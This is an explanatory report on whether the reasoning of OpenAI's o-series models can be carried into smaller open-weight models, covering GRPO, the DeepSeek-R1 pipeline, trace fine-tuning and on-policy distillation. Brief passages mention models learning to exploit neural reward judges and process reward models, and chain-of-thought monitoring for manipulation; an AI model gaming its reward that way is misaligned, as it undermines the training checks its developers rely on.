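# Whether the reasoning abilities of OpenAI's o-series models can be carried over into a smaller, openly released model

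## What the o-series models are and what carrying their reasoning over would mean

The o-series is a family of language models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024. These models write out long reasoning before they answer a question, which makes them much better than their predecessors at mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI has kept them closed, so the public can use them through its products and programming interface (API) but cannot download them. On 18 February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked users of X whether it would be more useful for the company's next open project to be "an o3-mini level model", which would be fairly small but still need GPUs (the graphics processors that run most AI), or "the best phone-sized model" it could build. The o3-mini option was ahead with about twelve hours of voting left, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman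 all but announces return to open source* (2025).

OpenAI had largely stopped publishing its models after GPT-4, and Altman had given security as the reason. A couple of weeks before the poll, he changed course, writing in a Reddit question session that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing models, though not all his colleagues agreed and it was not their top priority (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). Competition contributed a good deal to this change. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) presented even the 31 January launch of o3-mini, a closed model, in the context of R1's release.

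### How a reasoning model works

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are usually billions of numbers adjusted during training.

The model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the question, so it can do very little computation on a competition problem if it has to answer straight away. Writing five thousand tokens of working first, called a chain of thought, lets it do far more computation and use its own intermediate results.

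Even before the o-series, people had been getting better answers since 2022 by telling a model to "think step by step". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. OpenAI went further by training o1 to reason this way with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working.

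The post's central finding, shown in two charts, is that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose both as OpenAI put more computation into training and as the model spent more time thinking about each problem. Both charts have logarithmic axes, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount. On the 2024 exam, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, solved about 12% of the problems (9% in the post's own appendix), and o1 solved 74% at the first attempt. When it launched o3 seven months later, OpenAI (2025) reported that increasing both training computation and thinking time by another factor of ten still produced clear gains.

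OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by a model. It wanted to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation, for example. It argued that this requires the model to write its thoughts unaltered, so the chain of thought can't be trained to be presentable and is awkward to show customers. The company also cited "competitive advantage". This matters a great deal to anyone hoping to copy the ability, because the hidden text is the training data they would want.

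### The series and its retirement

The models came out over about nine months. The shutdown dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public schedule of model retirements. The API stops accepting requests for a model after its shutdown date.

| Model | First offered | Place in the series | API shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Early version of o1 | 28 July 2025 |
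| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Smaller and cheaper, aimed at maths and code | 27 October 2025 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Full version | 23 October 2026 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Successor to o1-mini | 23 October 2026 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Larger model, able to use tools such as web search and Python while it reasons | 11 December 2026 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Smaller companion to o3, also with tools | 23 October 2026 |
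| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | o3 with longer thinking time | 11 December 2026 |

By mid-November 2026, only o3 and o3-pro were left in the API, and OpenAI was already steering their users towards newer models. ChatGPT had dropped the series earlier. Mint's *End of the road for GPT-4o and GPT-5* (2026) reported that o4-mini was removed on 13 February 2026, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* gave 26 August as the last day for o3.

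Because the o-series has been retired, its published scores will not change, and a model that falls short of them today may pass them next year. The best closed models, however, have kept improving. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. Epoch AI's *o1-mini* page shows that the model ranked first of the 71 models tracked when it came out and now ranks 140th of 240. On the same index, Epoch AI's *o3-mini* page lists scores of 141 for that model, 139 for DeepSeek's open model of January 2025, and 173 for the best model to date. An open model could therefore match o3-mini and still be far behind the best models, so a claim that open models have "caught up" means little unless it specifies which models they have caught up with.

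Even "o3-mini level" covers a range of performance. Developers could set the model to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how long it thinks but not its parameters. OpenAI (2025) reported in its launch post that, in mathematics, o3-mini was about as good as o1-mini on low effort, about as good as o1 on medium, and better than both on high.

### What counts as small, and what counts as open

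OpenAI has never published a parameter count for any o-series model, so nobody outside the company can say how large o1 is or how much smaller o1-mini is. "Smaller" therefore has to mean small enough to run on a particular machine.

Three quantities matter here. The total number of parameters, together with the precision at which the machine stores them, fixes the memory a model needs:

memory in bytes ≈ total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

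A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Using fewer bits is called quantisation, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat. A phone's memory is modest and shared among everything it runs, so a phone-sized model has a few billion parameters at most. Reasoning models also need extra memory, because a model's working memory grows with the length of the text it has written.

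The number of active parameters is often much lower than the total. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks but use only a few of them for each token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B A22B gives both figures, 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes, and so how fast the model can run. It has little effect on how much memory the model needs, since any of the blocks may be used for the next token.

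Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's R1 are both free to download, but very few people could run them at home. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has more than a trillion parameters and takes over 600 gigabytes to download, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). One enthusiast ran a quantised copy on a personal computer, at half a token per second. At that speed, five thousand tokens of reasoning would take nearly three hours. The May 2025 version of R1 has 685 billion parameters.

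The models in question are open-weight, although Altman wrote of an "open source project" and the press mostly used his term. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the weights) and modify them, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. Few well-known open-weight models meet the stricter 2024 definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The AI definition requires the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent, all on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the system.

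The weights are what matters for the question of whether reasoning carries over. Anyone who has them can run the model privately, train it further, remove its refusals, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. A developer can withdraw a closed model on a date it chooses, as OpenAI is now doing with the o-series, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

### Three ways to carry the ability over

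People who ask whether o-series reasoning can be "transferred" may have quite different procedures in mind.

OpenAI could do this itself by training a small model with its own method and releasing it openly. It took the first step on the day the series began, when it announced o1-mini. OpenAI (2024) describes o1-mini as a smaller model geared towards science and mathematics during pretraining, then trained with the same reinforcement learning pipeline as o1. It scored 70.0% on the mathematics exam against o1's 74.4%, and its programming contest rating was 1650 against 1673. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, at 60.0% against 77.3%, which OpenAI attributed to o1-mini's lack of broad knowledge. On dates, biographies and trivia, it did no better than other small models. On OpenAI's own figures, then, a smaller model could keep most of the reasoning but much less of the knowledge.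 OpenAI took the second step in August 2025, when it released two open-weight reasoning models under the name gpt-oss.

OpenAI may also have used other in-house methods. In the Fortune report *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, Goldman (2024) called o3-mini "a smaller, distilled model", which would mean it learned partly from the outputs of a larger one. OpenAI's launch post for o3-mini does not describe it this way, so the phrase is weak evidence of distillation.

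Outsiders can also use distillation, the procedure that most worries closed developers. An outsider collects a large set of problems along with written solutions from a larger reasoning model, the teacher, then trains a small model, the student, to produce the same kind of text. If the teacher is an o-series model, the outsider gets only final answers and summaries, unless they can obtain the hidden reasoning. The obvious alternative is a teacher whose reasoning is visible, such as R1, which powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full chain of thought, according to Understanding AI. A student of R1 may end up reasoning as well as o1-mini did, but it will not have learned this from OpenAI's models.

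Finally, an outsider can reproduce the training method. This requires a capable starting model, many problems whose answers a program can check, and a lot of computation, but no access to the o-series. It develops a similar ability in another model, so strictly speaking nothing is carried over. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI announced o1, which suggests that the published outline of the method and the knowledge that it worked were a large part of what a competent competitor needed. The procedures can also be combined, since a model that one group trains independently can serve as an open teacher for everyone else.

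It matters which of these is meant. If small models can reason only when OpenAI trains them, OpenAI decides whether the ability spreads. If distillation works but independent reproduction does not, hiding the chain of thought is a serious barrier. If outsiders can reproduce the method, secrecy does little more than delay them.

### The tests

Five tests come up again and again in comparisons between open models and the o-series.

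- AIME is a fifteen-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it.
- GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine.
- Codeforces is a website for programming contests that gives its entrants Elo ratings, as in chess. OpenAI's figures come from contests it simulated under similar rules.
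- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problem reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The model must change the code so that a set of tests, which it cannot see, passes.
- Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of about 2,500 expert-written questions from across the academic subjects, meant to be harder than the exams models had begun to ace.

Some of these benchmarks are now too easy to distinguish the strongest models. o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME when it could run Python, and the best score Epoch AI lists on a mock version of the exam is 100%. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new releases; the top score on its *GPQA Diamond* page is 95.45%.

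SWE-bench Verified has worse problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that reject correct solutions. All the leading models OpenAI checked could also reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory, a sign that these were in their training data. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labelled "Flawed".

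GPQA Diamond is saturated, but it can still be used to check whether a small open model matches o1, because o1's score of 77.3% is well below the ceiling. It is of little use for measuring how far such a model is from the best models of 2026, whose scores are all close together near the top. Leaked questions make both comparisons less reliable, and they favour newer models, which have had more chances to be trained on them.

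Scores also depend on how many attempts the tester allows. The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and o1 scored 74% on AIME 2024 by that measure. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and to 93% when OpenAI used a scoring model to pick the best of 1,000. An open model's score from taking the most common answer should therefore be compared with o1's 83%, not its 74%.

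## How reasoning is trained and how it is transferred

OpenAI has disclosed only an outline of how it trained the o-series, without the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or the details of the models it started from. Any step-by-step account of reasoning training therefore describes another developer's method, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely that method resembles OpenAI's.

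The fullest account comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the R1 method. A longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds the training settings, the costs and some failed experiments.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The program might compare a number with a reference answer, or run the model's code against tests. DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

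DeepSeek's training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of separate attempts at the same problem. It picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so the attempts differ.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It ignores the reasoning in between.
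3. The training program computes an advantage for each attempt, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

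If the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, the mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

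If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. The standard deviation is also 0, so a program has to handle these cases separately. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

This is a serious problem for a weak model. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 92% of its groups of eight answers will contain no correct one. Doubling the group to sixteen, the size DeepSeek used, only lowers this to 85%. Generating these groups costs the developer money but doesn't improve the model. GRPO can make a model more likely to produce solutions it already finds occasionally, but it can't provide solutions the model never finds.

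DeepSeek's experience with small models only partly fits this. In its early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while models with 32 billion parameters or more improved a great deal. But *DeepSeek-R1* gives a different reason for the failures: as their answers grew longer, the small models tended to repeat themselves and made poor use of the extra length. Another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, did benefit. After about 10,000 training steps, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math specializes in mathematics, so it probably had more correct attempts to learn from. A model's starting ability seems to matter as well as its size.

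Before GRPO, the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it takes up a lot of memory. The prediction is also especially hard for a reasoning model, which may later reject what it has just written. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's average reward as its baseline.

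The full objective also limits how far the model can move. For attempt *i*, with advantage A, it is:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL(model‖reference)

Here ρ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio past a set limit. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself (KL, explained below, measures the difference between probability distributions). DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a long run.

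### The DeepSeek-R1 pipeline

DeepSeek first created R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that had only been through general pretraining. The instructions asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, each in its own marked section, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the format was right. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because, in its experience, models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

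Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, about the level of o1. Its answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not favour length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek therefore produced the behaviour OpenAI had described in o1 without giving the model examples of it during this training.

However, V3-Base was trained on web pages containing many answers by OpenAI models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the model may have learned from them indirectly, though it says it did not add such data on purpose. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it can't have learned o1's reasoning from the web. Its improvement in the experiment is good evidence that the method works without help from the o-series, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI's text contributed to R1's much higher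 scores.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, produced output that was hard to read, and often failed to follow instructions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in further stages. The table below gives the scores that Guo and colleagues report on AIME 2024 and on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
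|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning directly on V3-Base | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning V3-Base on thousands of cleaned-up traces | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning V3-Base again, on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well | 79.8% | 83.3% |

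To make the "cold start" data for Dev1, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's attempts at thousands of problems, kept those that were correct and readable, and had DeepSeek-V3 (its ordinary chat model) and human annotators rewrite them in a more natural style. Training on this small set made the model better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. During this stage, DeepSeek added a reward for writing the chain of thought in one language. In a separate experiment, this reward slightly lowered performance on code but made the output easier to read.

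Next, DeepSeek used Dev2 to produce a large training set. It sampled several answers to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces with mixed languages or long paragraphs, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. It added about 200,000 others for tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, for a total of 804,745. The samples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3-Base.

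Dev3 is the most informative row on transfer. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning V3-Base, which had never had any reinforcement learning, on the new set instead of continuing to train Dev2. Dev3 did at least as well on AIME as the model that had generated its reasoning samples. Most of what reinforcement learning had achieved could therefore be transferred to another model through text, at least when that model was just as large. The final stage mainly improved R1's general helpfulness and added less than two points on AIME.

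DeepSeek then created the distilled R1 models by fine-tuning six smaller open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. The name is slightly misleading because, according to the data section of *DeepSeek-R1*, their reasoning traces came from the Dev2 stage rather than the finished R1.

The traces were cheap to make. DeepSeek says creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $10,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The total for R1-Zero, R1 and the data was 147,000 hours, or $294,000. Neither figure includes pretraining V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero and R1 were trained.

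### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Fine-tuning on traces works in much the same way as pretraining, except that the text comes from a teacher. The student sees the problem and the teacher's solution up to some point, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss, known as cross-entropy, depends on the probability it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote:

loss = −log p(teacher's next token)

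If the student gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 (all examples here use natural logarithms). At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all the tokens, so the student learns most from the teacher's tokens to which it gave a low probability.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces avoids the difficulty a weak model has with GRPO. A trace of five thousand tokens gives the student five thousand small corrections, whereas GRPO derives a single number from an attempt of the same length. The student can also learn from problems it has never solved, because the teacher has solved them. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning alone took it to 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for fine-tuning on traces.

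Developers usually filter the traces, as DeepSeek did, by discarding those with a wrong final answer. But a trace can reach the right answer despite a bad step, and the student will learn that step too. Filtering also removes the problems that the teacher never solves.

*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why copying text should transfer an ability, using a derivation that goes back to Kim and Rush (2016). The derivation treats the teacher as a probability distribution over all the answers it might write, and the aim is to make the student's distribution as close to it as possible. Measuring the distance with KL divergence gives two terms, one of which depends only on the teacher, so training can ignore it. The other is the average of −log p(answer) over the teacher's answers, where p is the student's probability.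 There are too many possible answers to add up, so developers estimate the average from a sample. With one sampled answer per problem, this estimate is exactly the cross-entropy loss above.

The traces are a sample of what the teacher might have written, and a narrow sample may represent the teacher poorly. Yan and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as the teacher. They collected 50,000 mathematics answers at a low temperature, which makes a model stick to its most likely tokens, and 50,000 at a higher temperature, which gives more variety. The varied answers were harder for a 4-billion-parameter student to predict, but training on them led to scores 1.4 points higher on AIME 2024 and 4.2 points higher on AIME 2025 than training on the low-temperature answers. Doubling the number of varied answers brought no further gain on AIME 2024 but added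 2.8 points on AIME 2025. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the student's capacity was starting to limit its improvement.

A bigger weakness, called exposure bias, is that the student learns to predict each token from text written by a strong model, but in use has to predict it from its own text, including any mistakes. A student that makes an error once in a thousand tokens will make about five in a five-thousand-token chain of thought, and each may leave it in a situation that the teacher's traces don't cover. Traces in which the teacher corrects its own errors should help a little, though a small student tends to make different errors.

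The method is popular despite this because it needs only text. The teacher and student can differ completely in design and in how they divide text into tokens, and nobody needs access to the teacher's parameters.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation has the student write the text and the teacher mark it. It works as follows:

1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the same token.
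3. The training program compares the two probabilities and gives the token a score of log p(teacher) − log p(student).
4. The program makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the student wrote a token it had given a probability of 0.6. The score is +0.41 if the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.9, and −2.48 if the teacher gives it 0.05. In the second case, the student learns to avoid that step in that situation.

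In on-policy distillation, the student gets feedback on almost every token, as it does when learning from traces, but the feedback is on text it generated itself, as in reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only whether you won. Learning from traces is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner ends up in. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of your own moves.

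One example in the post is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the phrases leading the student to this mistake, but not the wrong final answer, since it followed from what the student had already written. GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the attempt, including any that were reasonable.

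DeepSeek had also tried to give feedback on each step of a solution by using a separate network, called a process reward model. But it had trouble defining a step, telling whether a step was correct, and stopping the model being trained from exploiting the reward model. On-policy distillation needs neither a separate reward model nor a reference answer, because the teacher's probabilities provide the whole score.

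Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues had already proposed a general version of the idea in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). Their method, generalized knowledge distillation, lets the developer choose what share of the training text the student writes and how to measure the difference between student and teacher. They tested it on students with 77 million to 800 million parameters. When the students wrote all the training text, they improved 2.1 times as much as with the usual methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. Those tasks need short answers, so the results alone could not show that the method would work for long reasoning.

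Stronger evidence came from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In figures that Thinking Machines Lab quotes from Alibaba's technical report, a student model already trained on traces scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own similar experiment. It fine-tuned a base model with 8 billion parameters on 400,000 traces, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with traces alone would have taken about 2 million traces and between 9 and 30 times as much computation. This estimate is an extrapolation, since nobody trained the model on 2 million traces. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, which is no larger than the student, so the experiment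 supports the claim that on-policy distillation is efficient but provides little evidence about how much of a large model's ability can be transferred to a small one.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 were all using on-policy distillation by April 2026. It also shows that the technique can fail badly, even when the teacher scores higher than the student.

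In one experiment, Li and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already improved through reinforcement learning. They first used its own earlier version as the teacher, and the student lost everything it had gained, as one might expect. Then they used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student on exams, but the student fell to about the same level as before. The two teachers had learned from the same data, and the outcome suggests that they scored possible next tokens in almost the same way, despite the larger one's better exam results.

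Li and colleagues conclude that a student model can learn from a teacher only under two conditions. The teacher must have learned something that the student's own training did not cover, which in their experiments usually came from additional reinforcement learning. The two models must also already reason in a similar way. When two teachers had about the same scores, a small base model learned more from the one whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own. This overlap rose from 72% to 91% during successful training runs but hardly changed in failed ones. If the two models reason too differently, first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's traces can make them similar enough.

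Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores became less reliable further into an attempt, and that training instability began in the later tokens and spread back to earlier ones. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem, so the technique may work least well on problems that need long reasoning.

This method also requires more access to the teacher than fine-tuning does. Someone has to obtain the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote and compare them with the student's, which doesn't work if the two models divide text into different tokens. OpenAI can do this in-house, but outsiders generally need an open-weight teacher they can run themselves. Yan and colleagues found a compromise that needs only text from the teacher. They cut off the student's attempt at a random point, had the teacher finish it, and trained the student on the continuations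 that passed their quality checks, so it learned to continue from its own unfinished work.

### Forward and reverse divergence

The choice of method also affects what the student learns when it can't learn everything. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, Q, is from another, P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P × log(P ÷ Q)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them usually changes its value. The forward divergence is KL(teacher‖student), and the reverse divergence is KL(student‖teacher).

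In a hypothetical problem with two good solution paths and one bad one, the teacher takes each good path 49% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time. Neither of the two students below matches the teacher.

| | Good path 1 | Good path 2 | Bad path | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
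| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Lower is better, so A scores better on the forward divergence and B scores better on the reverse divergence. Yet A solves the problem only 60% of the time, while B solves it 98%.

This is because the forward divergence weights each path by how often the teacher takes it. B almost never takes a path that the teacher takes about half the time, and that alone adds 0.49 × log(0.49 ÷ 0.02) = 1.57 to B's total. A takes the bad path 40% of the time, but this has little effect on A's total because the teacher rarely takes that path. The reverse divergence weights each path by how often the student takes it, so A's bad path adds 0.40 × log(0.40 ÷ 0.02) = 1.20 to A's total, and the good path that B rarely takes has little effect on B's.

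Fine-tuning on traces minimises the forward divergence, which still favours A after wrong answers are filtered out. With the teacher's bad path removed and the good paths at 50% each, A's forward divergence is 0.51, against 1.28 for the alternative. The student sees only good solutions, but the training pushes it to cover all of them, even if it has to spread its probability too thinly.

Thinking Machines Lab and Li and colleagues both describe a form of on-policy distillation that minimises the reverse divergence, but the definition doesn't require that direction. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their basic on-policy objective with the forward divergence and treated the direction as a separate choice. In their tests, moving towards the reverse divergence made the student's answers less varied and often better, but the best choice depended on the task.

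The choice between forward and reverse divergence matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher perfectly; if it could, both divergences would be zero. Minimizing the forward divergence pushes a small student to imitate everything the teacher does, even if it does much of it badly. Minimizing the reverse divergence pushes it to learn a few reliable ways of solving problems and give up the rest, which is often better for a small model that people will mostly ask for one answer at a time.

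On-policy distillation is not enough on its own, because the teacher scores only what the student writes. A good line of reasoning that the student never produces gets no score. This is one reason developers tend to fine-tune on traces first, to introduce new ways of reasoning, and then use on-policy distillation to make the student more reliable.

Specialising also has a drawback that a single-attempt score does not show. Suppose the two students keep the same habits on a new problem where only the second path works. With eight attempts, A has a 94% chance of finding the solution at least once, and B has a 15% chance. If the developer then tried to improve B further with GRPO, 85% of its groups of eight attempts on that problem would contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal.

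## The main views on transfer and on open release

A small model usually scores higher on exams after being fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning. Researchers disagree about what the small model learns from this, and so about how much the approach can achieve. Companies and campaigners also disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of capable models.

### Reasoning is cheap to carry over

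Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, give the most optimistic account, which rests on two premises. The first is that a modern base model already holds the knowledge it needs for hard problems. By their figures, Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens of all kinds, but Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone. The second is that a well-written solution, which breaks a problem into explicit steps, can show the model how to use that knowledge, provided it has room to reason at length. They used 817 examples, and conclude that the number a developer needs depends on how much knowledge the base model holds and not on how hard the target problems are.

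Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *s1* with 1,000 traces, and found that training on all 59,000 they had collected brought no substantial gain. Sky-T1, another open model, was trained on 17,000. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states most directly that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

Building these small datasets took work that their size doesn't reflect. Ye and colleagues picked their 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, partly by discarding any that strong reasoning models such as R1 solved too often, so they relied on models that had already been trained. Muennighoff and colleagues also acknowledge that a model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained on 800 times as many traces, outperformed theirs. They leave open whether 1,000 traces could ever match it. A thousand examples may be enough to get a model to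 reason, but not to reach its best performance.

### Imitation copies style and narrow skills

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued for pessimism about transfer more than a year before o1. Several groups had recently fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and Vicuna's developers claimed their model had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande's team trained its own imitation models, with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output that people had posted online.

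About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, these models did no better than the models they were trained from, and sometimes worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model with the most training data also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original model. In one answer to a technical question, an imitation model matched ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but the content was completely wrong.

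Imitation worked much better when Gudibande and colleagues targeted a single skill. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 trivia questions with answers in the style of the Natural Questions test, and trained Meta's LLaMA models on those instead. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test.

| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 trivia questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

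The trivia data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT, while the conversations left it 5 points further behind.

Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its capabilities from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little to them and only in areas the fine-tuning data covers. On this view, a weak base model can't match a strong one across all tasks through limited fine-tuning on the strong model's outputs. They also expect the teacher's ability to be a rough upper limit on the student's. They advise open developers to build better base models.

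Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) devote much of *O1 Replication Journey* to warning against reliance on distillation, even though their own distilled model solved one more AIME problem than o1-preview. They apply the idea of a ceiling to reasoning, arguing that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. They also argue that a laboratory that relies on distillation won't learn to build the underlying technology and will fall further behind those that do. They still call distillation a valuable tool.

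A student model can outperform its teacher. DeepSeek's Dev3 did better on AIME than its teacher, Dev2, after learning only from Dev2's correct answers. The teacher still limits the student to some extent, because the student gets no examples of problems that the teacher never solves.

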